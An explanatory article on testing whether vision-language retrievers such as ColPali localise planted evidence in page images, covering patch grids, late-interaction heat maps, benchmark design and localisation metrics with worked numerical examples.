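# Testing whether vision-language models find the right image region: needle-in-a-haystack benchmarks and localisation metrics

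## What does it mean for a model to localise an image region?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together and produces text or, in models built for search, lists of numbers that a program can compare. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, read scanned invoices and find the right page in an archive of PDFs. A model localises an image region correctly if the place indicated by the model, or by a picture made from its internal numbers, is where the evidence for the task appears in the image.

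Someone who gets a figure from a two-hundred-page report wants to check it, and several tools now help by laying a coloured heat map over the page. It is hard to judge whether to trust the heat map on ordinary pages, because nobody knows for certain which marks the model needed. *Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) addresses this by generating images in which one known square holds the target, then checking whether the heat map peaks on that square. What this check can show depends on how the model processes the image, since it transforms the image considerably before the heat map is produced.

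### From a page to a grid of vectors

Zimmermann and Boussard illustrate the process with a page image 1,113 pixels wide and 1,255 high. They run it through models including ColPali, which Faysse and colleagues introduced in *ColPali* (2024) to search document pages by their image, without first extracting the text. ColPali extends PaliGemma, a general-purpose model, and handles images the way Beyer, Steiner and colleagues describe in *PaliGemma* (2024).

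The software first resizes the page to a fixed square, 448 by 448 pixels in ColPali's case, without keeping its proportions, so a tall page comes out squashed. The software then divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a size that *PaliGemma 2* (2024) states. Since 448 / 14 = 32, this gives a 32 by 32 grid, or 1,024 patches. On the example page, each patch covers about 35 by 39 pixels of the original scan, enough for a few letters of ordinary print.

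The vision encoder, a network called SigLIP, then turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes all the vectors through 27 layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others. A single matrix multiplication then converts the vectors to the length the language model requires. The converted vectors are the visual tokens. They go before the text tokens, which are vectors for words or pieces of words, and the language model processes them all as one sequence.

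The visual token for row 5, column 9 has a fixed position in the grid, but its contents come partly from elsewhere on the page. In PaliGemma, image tokens also take in information from the user's prompt. ColPali's image tokens cannot take in information from a search query, because ColPali encodes the pages before any query exists. It encodes every page with the same instruction, "Describe the image".

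Other models merge patches before the language model receives them. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that accepts images of varying size and compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one visual token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches but only 64 visual tokens, plus two markers for the start and end of the image. Faysse and colleagues built a second retriever, ColQwen2, on this model and capped it at 768 visual tokens per page. Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, merges more heavily. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the input is fixed at 896 by 896 pixels and the output at 256 vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the model averages neighbouring patches to reduce a 64 by 64 grid to 16 by 16.

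For the same example page, the three models end up with quite different grids (width first):

| Model | Page after resizing | Patches | Visual tokens | Part of the original scan behind one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColPali | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | about 35 × 39 pixels |
| ColQwen2 | 728 × 784 | 52 × 56 | 26 × 28 = 728 | about 43 × 45 pixels |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 = 256 | about 70 × 78 pixels |

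Gemma 3 takes the highest-resolution input but produces the coarsest grid of visual tokens. A map made from those tokens cannot separate two short words that fall inside the same grid cell, however well the model reads them. The Gemma team reports that resizing can also make small text unreadable and small objects disappear, and offers an optional procedure that cuts a large image into crops and encodes each one separately.

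(Zimmermann and Boussard's prose on these architectures is loose, and a reader who compares it with the models' own papers will trip over it. They give ColPali a 32 by 32 "convolutional patch embedding", where 32 is the number of patches along a side. They credit ColQwen2 with ColPali's vision transformer, though Qwen2-VL has its own encoder of about 675 million parameters. For Gemma 3 they write of global average pooling, which would leave one vector for the whole image, and of cross-attention, a mechanism that links two separate sequences. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a single joint sequence, in which attention runs in both directions among the image tokens. The grid sizes in Zimmermann and Boussard's figures do agree with the models' papers.)

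Newer models keep changing these details, so a test that assumes one particular grid has to be adjusted for the next model. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches, so by the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) an 896 by 896 image becomes 784 visual tokens, compared with 1,024 in its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder and takes pixel patches straight into the language model, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes.

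### Ways to read out a place

No single number inside a vision-language model represents the location of an image region. Researchers infer the location in at least five ways, which produce different kinds of results.

The most direct way to find out where a model locates something in an image is to ask it. Many models can write a point or a box as part of their output. PaliGemma has 1,024 special location tokens, each standing for one slice of the image's height or width. Qwen2-VL writes ordinary digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so its box for "the eyes on a giraffe" in one training example runs from (176, 106) to (232, 160). *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model select a visual token instead of writing digits. The model emits a special token, compares its vector with that of every visual token, and takes the best match. Two further steps narrow the choice to one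 of the original patches and then to one of nine spots within it, which gives a precision of about 4.7 pixels. In every variant, the location is one of the model's answers, and it can be right or wrong independently of any other answer about the same image.

A similarity map can be computed without such a request. It is a grid showing the cosine similarity between the vector of one word in the query and each visual token. Each value is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when their directions are closer.

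Attention weights come from the model's own working. When a layer updates the vector of some token, it gives each other token *j* a weight

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* and *k* are learned transformations of the token vectors and *d* is their length. The weight records how large a share token *j* has in the mixture at that one step. There are many steps: the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers in its language model, each with several sets of weights running in parallel, so somebody has to decide which to show or how to average them. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) reads the weights from the last token of the answer. One of its tasks shows a 24 by 24 grid with a single red cell and asks for the cell's coordinates, which makes it possible to set the written answer and the attention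 map side by side.

Gradient and occlusion maps both start from the output score *y* that the model gives to its answer for an image *x*. A gradient map shows ∂*y*/∂*x* for each pixel or patch, which is how fast the score would change if that spot changed by a tiny amount. An occlusion map shows how far the score falls when patch *i* is covered, *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x* with patch *i* covered). Occlusion is slow, since a 32 by 32 grid takes 1,024 extra runs for one image. The result also depends on what covers the patch, since a white square changes a white page less than a grey square does.

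A saliency map is any grid of this kind that is meant to show how much each part of an image mattered to the output. Zimmermann and Boussard argue that similarity maps often do not qualify as saliency maps, because cosine similarity is calculated without reference to the model's decision. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input. It found that attention was the most common basis for explanations and that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic.

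### How a search score becomes a heat map

ColPali's heat map is a by-product of how the model searches. In visual document retrieval, the user types a query and the system ranks page images by how well they match it. Older systems first extract the text, using character recognition and layout detection. Faysse and colleagues measured 7.22 seconds to process a page this way, including captioning the figures, and 0.39 seconds with ColPali.

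The simplest way to compare a query with a page is to boil each down to one vector and measure the similarity of the two. This discards position altogether, since an average over 1,024 patches no longer belongs to any of them. Late interaction keeps all the vectors. The method comes from ColBERT, a text search model that Khattab and Zaharia published in 2020, and it postpones the comparison between query and document until both have gone through the network separately. ColPali shortens every output vector to 128 numbers and scores a page *d* for a query *q* as

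$$\mathrm{LI}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\;\max_{1\le j\le N_d}\;\langle E_q^{(i)}, E_d^{(j)}\rangle$$

Here $E_q^{(i)}$ is the vector of the *i*-th query token, $E_d^{(j)}$ is the *j*-th vector of the page, and the angle brackets denote the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries). For each query token, the formula takes the largest dot product with any page vector, then adds up these values. When all vectors have length 1, the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

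A toy case with vectors of two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the query have two tokens, "Kazakhstan" = (1, 0) and "offshore" = (0, 1). Let the page have three patches: A, with the word Kazakhstan on it, has the vector (0.96, 0.28); B, with the word offshore, has (0.28, 0.96); and C, a piece of blank margin, has (0.80, −0.60). The dot products are:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
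| "Kazakhstan" | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| "offshore" | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.60 |

The best match in both the top and bottom rows is 0.96, so the page scores 1.92. The program computes this sum for every page in the collection and sorts the pages by score.

ColPali's software makes a heat map for each query token by taking that token's row of this table, which has 1,024 entries in the real model, and arranging it as a 32 by 32 grid. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the page, smooths it by interpolation and overlays it on the image in colour. The smoothing makes the map look more detailed than it is, because the map is still computed from only 1,024 numbers.

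Late interaction greatly improves search quality. Faysse and colleagues measured the gain with nDCG@5, a score out of 100 for how well the top five results are ordered. A single-vector version of the same model averaged 58.8, and ColPali averaged 81.3. Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, retrained both from scratch and found a gap of 27.1 points.

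The maps can look persuasive too. For a query about the hour of the day with the most electricity generation, the map for the token "hour" highlights the words "hourly" and "hours" on the page, as well as the hour axis of a chart. For a question about Kazakhstan's oil, the map for the token "Kazakhstan" highlights every patch with that word, as well as the patch with "Kashagan", an oil field off the country's coast.

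The documentation for Sentence Transformers, a software library that offers these maps for several models, makes the stronger claim that a ranking can be traced back to the exact patches that produced it, because the score is a sum of best matches. This is arithmetically correct, and it sets ColPali apart from Gemma 3, which computes no such sum when it answers. But the maps differ from the sum in some ways.

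The map shows every similarity, while the score uses only the highest one in each row. In the toy case, patch C has a similarity of 0.80 to "Kazakhstan" but adds nothing to the score. Faysse and colleagues noticed a few blank patches with high similarity in their own examples too, and suggest that the network uses them to store information about the page as a whole. The map also leaves out some of the page's vectors. Besides the 1,024 visual tokens, ColPali stores six for the fixed instruction, and a query token's best match may be one of those six. The query also includes padding tokens that correspond to no word. These seem to matter little for ColPali, since Qiao and colleagues found that counting only the tokens of the query's words lowered search quality by 0.1% on average over four datasets.

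A more awkward problem is that the best match is often a patch next to the right one. Qiao and colleagues traced how ColQwen2 matched the query "what services does health team works provide" to image patches. The token "services" matched a patch containing that word. "Health" and "team" each matched the patch just above the right one, and "provide" matched both a patch with the letters "ctices" and a piece of white background. Each visual token includes information from its surroundings, so a near miss like this may be a good match for the model, but a test that accepts only the exact patch will count it as a failure.

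### The needle test, and three separate questions

Planting evidence in the input comes from work on long texts. In November 2023 Kamradt released a small program called Needle In A Haystack to test whether language models can retrieve a fact from anywhere in a very long input. Following its instructions, which LOOM-Scope's *NIAH* reproduces, the tester puts a random statement (the needle) into a long document (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. The tester then repeats this with the needle at different depths and with documents of different lengths. This produces a chart of depth against length that shows where retrieval fails.

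Kamradt's program has the needle's position but scores only the model's answer. Zimmermann and Boussard move the needle into an image, as one patch in a grid of otherwise blank or distracting patches, and score the map instead, so the two tests measure different things despite sharing a name. A planted needle lets us ask three questions, and their answers can differ more easily than one might expect.

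A model that writes text answers correctly when it produces the right words, and a retriever like ColPali does so when it ranks the right page first. Either can do this without using the image. For example, a model asked which country the Kashagan field belongs to may well answer from its training data, even with the page blanked out.

**Did it indicate the right place?** Localisation in the strict sense means that the place the model or the map indicates matches the target region, which is the patch or patches where the benchmark put the needle. A model can localise correctly and still give the wrong answer, for example by pointing to the correct box on an invoice but misreading an 8 as a 3.

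**Did it use that place?** Here the concern is faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what actually drove the output. Return to the toy page. The map for "Kazakhstan" peaks on patch A, exactly where it should. Strike patch A from the table, though, and the score drops only from 1.92 to 1.76, because the blank margin takes over as best match. If the next-best page in the collection scores 1.70, the ranking does not change at all. The map was right about the place, and the search result did not depend on it. (In a real model, covering the patch would also alter the vectors of all the other patches, so one has to run the model again to find out.)

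To test whether a model uses an image region to produce its answer, an experimenter has to cover the needle, move it or replace it with a different word, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Neither Kamradt's score nor a count of correctly placed peaks measures this.

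## How is a planted-evidence test built for an image split into patches?

Zimmermann and Boussard draw each page as a grid of equal cells and size the page so that the model splits it into patches along the same lines, so they know which entry of the heat map corresponds to the needle. They make four kinds of page, from a black square on white to a word surrounded by filler text, and for each kind they place the needle in every cell in turn.

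The paper refers to an appendix for patch sizes, grid sizes and font sizes, but the version in the conference proceedings has no appendix. It also announces a toolkit without giving a link. Anyone rebuilding the test can work out most of the missing numbers from the models' own grids, but will have to choose the rest.

### Sizing the page for each model

For ColPali, a page drawn at 448 by 448 pixels with 14-pixel cells is not resized, so each cell becomes one patch. Models that merge patches need larger cells, because their maps have one entry per visual token. A ColQwen2 token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so both sides of the page must be multiples of 28. Its cap of 768 tokens limits a square page to 756 pixels per side, or 27 by 27 cells. Gemma 3 needs a page of 896 by 896 pixels with 56-pixel cells.

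Giving all three models the same file would break this. ColPali would shrink the 756-pixel page to 448 pixels, making each cell 16.6 pixels wide. That is too wide for a 14-pixel patch, so every needle would lie across at least four patches. Much smaller mismatches can matter in models that choose their grid by image size. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) reports a case in which one extra pixel of height made MiniCPM split an image into two tiles instead of four and flipped its answer.

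The trouble with a straddling needle is partly one of bookkeeping. Suppose a 14-pixel black square sits half a patch too far right and half a patch too low. It now covers a quarter of each of four patches, none of which is black any more, and the tester has to decide whether a peak on any of the four counts as a hit. Georgiou (2025), in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, put a number on the same problem for boxes of text. For a box of width *w* and height *h*, and patches of side *s*, the share of the touched patches' area that belongs to the box is

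$$\frac{w \cdot h}{(w+s)(h+s)}$$

For a small label of 50 by 20 pixels in ColPali, this comes to 46%. The formula is better read as giving a typical value, because its denominator is the average area that a randomly placed box touches. Georgiou presents the figure as a ceiling, which can't be right because a well-placed label touches only 4 by 2 patches and reaches 64%. A badly placed one touches 5 by 3 and drops to 34%.

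Straddling a patch boundary can also change what the model perceives. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested this with small classifiers trained to recover the cells of a drawn grid from a vision encoder's output. The image stayed at 512 by 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches, and only the number of cells varied. A 32 by 32 grid puts exactly one cell in each patch, while a 48 by 48 grid fits one and a half cells along each side of a patch, so boundaries split many cells. Denser grids were generally harder, but difficulty could differ a lot between neighbouring grid sizes. The classifiers recovered cells inside a single patch better than cells split by a boundary. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) slid pages of text across the patch grid of DeepSeek-OCR, a text-reading model, two pixels at a time. On moderately crowded pages, text that the model had garbled became readable again at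 a suitable offset, but on pages with less text the offset hardly mattered.

However, *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) moved a printed number sideways across the image and found that most of the models tested read it worse when it lay entirely inside a patch than when a vertical patch boundary cut it. The exception was Fuyu-8B, which has larger patches. So it isn't safe to assume that an aligned needle is always easier to read. Perfect alignment also removes information. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) explains that when plain-coloured cells coincide with patches, every edge falls between two patches. An aligned black needle therefore reaches the encoder as a uniformly black patch with no outline.

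On the balance of evidence, I think alignment is still the right default for this benchmark, because a "miss" has no clear meaning without it.

Words on real pages fall anywhere on the grid, though, so an aligned score covers only one possible offset. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) offers a remedy that a benchmark could use. It runs the unchanged model with the patch grid starting at several different offsets, then realigns the outputs and averages them. Each extra offset requires one more run.

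### Four kinds of page

The simplest dataset, Patch, consists of white cells and a single black one. It contains no text, so it tests whether the map responds to the black cell.

A similarity map needs a query, and Zimmermann and Boussard do not state which one they used, in the paper or on their conference poster. "Black", "black square" and "the dark patch" are all plausible, and they could give different maps. None resembles ColPali's training data. *ColPali* reports a training set of 118,695 pairs of a query and a document page, 63% from academic datasets and 37% from web PDFs with machine-written questions. A poor score on the black patch could therefore be due to the unusual page, the unusual query or both.

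The Single-word dataset puts a high-contrast word in the special cell and leaves the other cells blank. In this and later datasets, the query is the needle word itself, so the model can match letters in the query to shapes on the page. But the needle is still the only object present, so a map that always peaked on whatever wasn't white would score perfectly on both of these datasets, whatever the query.

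Multi-words prevents that shortcut by filling all the other cells with copies of a second word, the distractor, so the map has to highlight one word over another. The test has two versions, one with a distractor related in meaning to the needle and one with an unrelated distractor.

In the last dataset, Text, the other cells contain lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler. This looks most like a printed page, and the poster calls it the "hardest real-world case", though ColPali and ColQwen2 did better on text-rich pages than on sparse ones. Moving from Multi-words to Text replaces one repeated word with many different words. It also places an English adjective among Latin words, which could make the adjective easier to pick out. A difference in score between the two datasets therefore can't be attributed to realism alone.

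### Choosing the words

Zimmermann and Boussard begin with 2,000 English adjectives of restricted length from a word list at MIT. They add 10 invented words of the same length, generated with Faker, a program for producing dummy data. Keeping the length constant prevents the needle from standing out by its length.

They then look up each word in fastText, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers per word, and scale every vector to length 1. They compute the cosine similarity of all 2,019,045 possible pairs of the 2,010 words. A pair counts as related if the cosine is above 0.7 and as unrelated if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and they discard the rest. They draw ten pairs at random from each group, with a fixed seed so that the draw can be repeated.

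"Related" has a loose meaning here. Word vectors of this kind place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so opposites such as "northern" and "southern" tend to score high. FastText also builds its vectors partly from fragments of spelling, which tends to raise the scores of pairs that share letters. These pairs also look alike, so a model might confuse related words because of their shape rather than their meaning. A rebuilt version of the test could control for this by matching the two groups on how many letters the paired words share.

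The invented words would be useful for checking whether a model can match a string it has never seen. But only 10 of the 2,010 words are invented, so only about one pair in a hundred contains one. A draw of ten pairs will probably contain none, unless invented words pass the thresholds much more often than real words do.

### One needle on a nine-cell page

Zimmermann and Boussard illustrate their datasets on a 3 by 3 grid with the needle at position (2, 0). They write positions as (x, y) in one place and as (row, column) in another, which puts (2, 0) in opposite corners. Here, positions are (row, column), counted from zero. The example uses an imaginary model with 56-pixel visual tokens, like Gemma 3's, that accepts a page of 168 by 168 pixels. The needle is "quiet" and the distractor is "noisy".

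The program draws "quiet" in the bottom left cell, which runs from pixel 0 to 56 across and from 112 to 168 down, and "noisy" in the other eight. It stores the needle's index. Counting cells from left to right and top to bottom, row 2, column 0 has index 2 × 3 + 0 = 6. The model then encodes the page and the query "quiet", and the program computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each of the nine visual tokens. The values below are made up:

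| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Row 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Row 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The peak similarity, 0.44, is in the bottom right corner, on a copy of "noisy". The program records a miss at (2, 0), along with the needle's similarity of 0.41, the one cell that scored higher, and the distance of two cells between the peak and the needle. The benchmark uses these results to calculate its four metrics.

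Next the program redraws the page with "quiet" in another cell, and repeats this until the needle has appeared in every cell. The nine images give a grid of nine results. The program then starts again with a new pair of words. After 20 runs it averages the results for each cell, so if the map found the needle at (2, 0) in 7 runs, that cell of the final chart shows an accuracy of 0.35.

Sweeping every position has a precedent in *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), which hid coloured handwritten digits at each possible place in a set of images and checked whether the model could name them. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed the same content at different locations on a background and compared its vectors inside Qwen2-VL. The vectors grew more alike in the later layers of the vision encoder, but clear traces of position remained, so testing a needle only in the middle of the page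 gives little evidence about how well the model would find it in the corners.

The full sweep is practical for small models. On ColPali's grid a black patch has 1,024 possible positions, so 20 runs process 20,480 images, which takes a little over two hours at the 0.39 seconds per page that Faysse and colleagues measured. For this dataset most of that time may be wasted, because the images are the same in every run and the model should return the same results each time unless the query changes.

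Twenty runs is rather few for the word datasets. A cell with 10 hits in 20 has an accuracy of 0.50, and the formula Zimmermann and Boussard use for their 95% confidence intervals gives a range of about 0.26 to 0.74. Patterns across many cells can still be informative, but a difference between two neighbouring cells usually isn't.

### Reading the map back correctly

The example skipped over two steps where a rebuilt test can go wrong without any error message.

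The test's designer must also choose a query vector. A single word may become several tokens, each with its own map. Gemma 3, for example, splits "Kazakhstan" into three tokens. The metrics need a single map, and Zimmermann and Boussard do not explain how they combine several. The Sentence Transformers software can add the maps or take the highest value at each patch, and the two results can peak in different places. It also removes the tokens that surround the real query, such as ColPali's padding tokens, because their signals distort the map.

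The order of the axes can also cause mistakes. *colpali-engine 0.3.17* (Faysse, Sibille and Wu, 2026), the official code for ColPali, returns each map with the horizontal position first, whereas Sentence Transformers puts the row first. Someone who mixes up the two conventions will look for the bottom-left needle in the top-right corner, and the code won't raise an error if the grid is square.

On ColQwen2's grids, which are often not square, assuming the wrong width can move a patch to the opposite side of the page. On the page with 26 columns and 28 rows, visual token 700 belongs in row 26, column 24, near the bottom right corner. A program that assumes 28 columns puts it in row 25, column 0, at the left edge. This error could be mistaken for a spatial bias in the model. ColQwen2's similarity-map functions have needed at least one fix, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of colpali-engine*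 lists under 18 April 2025 without describing the fault. A simple safeguard is to plant needles in all four corners and inspect the raw maps before running anything else.

### How large should the needle be?

A black square can fill a patch of any size, but a word must be large enough to read. An eight-letter word placed inside one of ColPali's 14-pixel patches gets less than two pixels of width per letter. Zimmermann and Boussard acknowledge this and let some words span several patches, counting a peak on any of them as correct. They mention "in-grid" and "out-grid" settings, which presumably refer to words that stay inside one cell and words that don't.

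*Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the size of an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch as 2,481 by 3,507 pixels. On that scan, 12-point type is 50 pixels high, and ColPali's resizing reduces it to about 6. A needle that fills the height of a 14-pixel patch is as tall as 26-point type, the size of a heading, so a model that finds it may still miss the same word in a footnote.

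The size of the print matters relative to the size of the patch. *Improving Language Understanding from Screenshots* (2024) notes that, for models that read text as images, enlarging the patch has much the same effect as shrinking the font, since both put more content into each patch. It also mentions earlier work that laid out text so that every word took up exactly two patches. This layout would suit a needle test well because the target region would be the same size for every word.

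Merging patches complicates the comparison between models. At seven pixels per letter, an eight-letter word is 56 pixels wide, which is one visual token in Gemma 3 and four in ColPali. Gemma 3 has to encode the whole word in one vector, while ColPali may succeed by matching any of four fragments. The odds of a lucky guess are equal for the word, at 1 in 256 for Gemma 3 and 4 in 1,024 for ColPali. For the black patch, they are 1 in 256 for Gemma 3 and 1 in 1,024 for ColPali. Gemma 3's black patch also covers four times as large a share of the page.

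Aligning the needle with each model's patches makes that model's result easy to interpret, but it makes models harder to compare because each is tested on a slightly different page. The alternative is to draw one page for every model, store the needle's box in pixels, and use a conversion such as Georgiou's to find the patches it touches in each model. Some needles will then straddle patch boundaries again. Running both versions would show how much of the gap between two models comes from how the page is drawn.

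The benchmark uses black on white throughout, which is the easiest contrast. This is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves out grey table text, stamps and faded scans. Lowering the contrast in steps would take little extra work, since the program already draws every page.

### What control costs

Drawing the pages instead of using real documents lets the tester know exactly where the target is without anyone marking it by hand. The tester can also change the distractor while leaving everything else alone, or move the needle to a corner where real pages rarely have anything important. Since the page contains no facts, the model can't rely on what it already knows about the subject.

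The drawback is that a planted adjective sits alone in its cell, whereas a word on a real page has neighbours that help to identify it. A number in a table, for example, gets its meaning from the row label and column heading, and a retriever may well use both to match a question. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about needle tests for text, which usually isolate the target phrase from its context and so may reveal little about how models recall information in natural documents.

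*Visual Haystacks* (2025) raises a different objection, to needles made of text laid over a picture. It argues that such tests measure whether a model can read characters, not whether it can find objects or reason about them. This is a fair criticism of a test for photographs or video. It applies less to ColPali and ColQwen2, which are meant to find pages of text. But these models also have to handle charts and diagrams, and none of the four datasets contains any.

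Another weakness is that the needle is always the odd one out. It is the only black cell, the only word, the only word that differs from the rest, or the only English word in a page of Latin. A map could peak on it because it is unusual, regardless of the query. The datasets include no control for this, but one is easy to add by keeping the page the same and changing the query, first to the distractor and then to a word that appears nowhere on the page. If the peak stays on the needle in both cases, the map is responding to the needle's oddity and not to the queried word.

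## What do localisation metrics measure, and what do they miss?

After a needle test, the tester has thousands of similarity maps and, for each one, a list of the patches that hold the needle. To compare models, the tester has to reduce each map to a number. Zimmermann and Boussard use four metrics for this, and several more come from research on image classifiers and human eye movements. The choice of metric matters because the same map can score perfectly on one and barely better than chance on another.

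### The benchmark's four metrics

In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the map's value at patch *i*, *n* is the number of patches, and *I* is the set of patches that hold the needle. The peak is the patch with the highest value.

Accuracy is 1 if the peak is a needle patch and 0 otherwise. A random map scores |*I*|/*n* on average, or 1 in 1,024 for a black patch in ColPali.

Score is the average similarity of the needle patches:

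$$\mathrm{Score}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}s_i$$

Score lies between −1 and 1 because the values are cosines. It has no general chance level, because the typical similarity between a word and an unrelated patch differs between models.

Rank is the share of patches with a higher value than the best needle patch:

$$\mathrm{Rank}=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{j : s_j>\max_{i\in I}s_i\}\bigr|$$

The best value is 0 and the worst is just under 1. A random map averages about 0.5 if the needle fills one patch. (Zimmermann and Boussard describe Rank as a position counted from 1, but their formula gives the top patch 0.)

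Distance measures how far the peak lies from the nearest needle patch, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal:

$$\mathrm{Dist}=\frac{\min_{i\in I}\lVert p_{\max}-p_i\rVert}{\sqrt{(H-1)^2+(W-1)^2}}$$

Here *p* is a patch's row and column, and the grid has *H* rows and *W* columns. A hit gives 0, and a miss with the needle and the peak in opposite corners gives 1. If both fall at random on a 32 by 32 grid, the average is about 0.38.

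The benchmark reports one random baseline per metric, calculated for a single patch. This suits the black patch but not a word that spans several patches. With *k* needle patches out of *n*, a random map's expected Rank is (*n* − *k*)/((*k* + 1)*n*), because only the best-ranked needle patch counts. This gives 0.20 for a word that covers four ColPali patches and 0.50 for the same word inside one Gemma 3 token, even though a random map has a 1 in 256 chance of a hit in both cases.

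### Metrics from research on classifiers and eye movements

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game to compare heat maps for image classifiers. The tester takes a photograph that contains, for example, a dog, makes a heat map for the class "dog", and counts a hit if the map's maximum falls on the dog. The result is the proportion of trials that are hits. The benchmark's Accuracy is calculated the same way, but with patches.

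The rules of the pointing game vary. *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a maximum as a hit if it falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it, and averages results across object classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In ColPali's 448-pixel image, 15 pixels is about one patch. A similar tolerance would count the near misses that Qiao and colleagues observed in ColQwen2 as hits, but it would also make a lucky hit up to nine times as likely.

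Energy share uses the whole map instead of the peak. It is the fraction of the map's total value that lies inside the target:

$$\mathrm{Share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and a random map scores the fraction of the image that the target covers. The formula only works if no value is negative, but cosine similarities can be. In ColPali's results for the black patch, the needle's own similarity ranges from −0.13 to 0.37 depending on its position. Papers on classifiers usually take absolute values first, which makes sense for gradients because a large negative number still indicates influence. With similarities, −0.3 would then count as much as 0.3, so setting negative values to zero is a better choice.

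Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions. The tester picks a threshold, calls the patches above it *P*, and divides the number of patches that *P* and the target have in common by the number that belong to either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap I|}{|P\cup I|}$$

This score also ranges from 0 to 1. If the needle fills one patch and *P* consists of the *k* highest patches, a random map averages 1/*n* for any *k*, but the best possible score is only 1/*k*.

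The last two metrics come from the study of where people look. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analysed eight metrics, including the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on 300 photographs with the recorded eye movements of 39 viewers. To compute AUC, the tester lowers a threshold from the map's highest value to its lowest, plots the share of needle patches above the threshold against the share of other patches above it, and measures the area under the curve. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen needle patch has a higher value than a randomly chosen other patch, with a tie counting as half, and this definition is easier to use by hand. AUC ranges from 0 to 1, and chance is 0.5. For a needle of one patch and no ties, Rank = (1 − AUC)(*n* − 1)/*n*, so reporting both is redundant.

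Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the map's standardised value at the target:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. Chance is 0, and a value of 1 means that the needle lies one standard deviation above the map's average. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) applied AUC and NSS to explanation maps by putting a thresholded target region in place of the points where people looked.

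### Two maps scored by hand

Take a page of 4 by 4 patches with the needle at row 2, column 0, counting from zero. Map A looks like this:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Row 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Row 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Row 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Map B is nearly flat, with 0.21 at the needle and 0.20 everywhere else.

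In map A, the peak is at row 0, column 3, not on the needle, so Accuracy is 0. Two patches have higher values than the needle, so Rank is 2/16 = 0.125. The peak is two rows and three columns from the needle, a distance of √13 ≈ 3.61. Dividing this by the diagonal, √18 ≈ 4.24, gives a Distance of 0.85. The values sum to 3.87, so the needle's energy share is 0.40/3.87 ≈ 0.10. The needle has a higher value than 13 of the other 15 patches, so AUC is 13/15 ≈ 0.87. The map's mean is 0.242 and its standard deviation is 0.088, so the needle is 1.80 standard deviations above the mean.

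In map B, the peak is at the needle, so Accuracy is 1 and both Rank and Distance are 0. The energy share is 0.21/3.21 ≈ 0.065.

| Metric | Best possible | Random map | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pointing game) | 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 1 | none | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Rank | 0 | 0.47 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Distance | 0 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Energy share | 1 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
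| IoU, highest patch | 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 1 |
| IoU, four highest patches | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IoU, patches above half the peak | 1 | varies | 0.33 | 0.063 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
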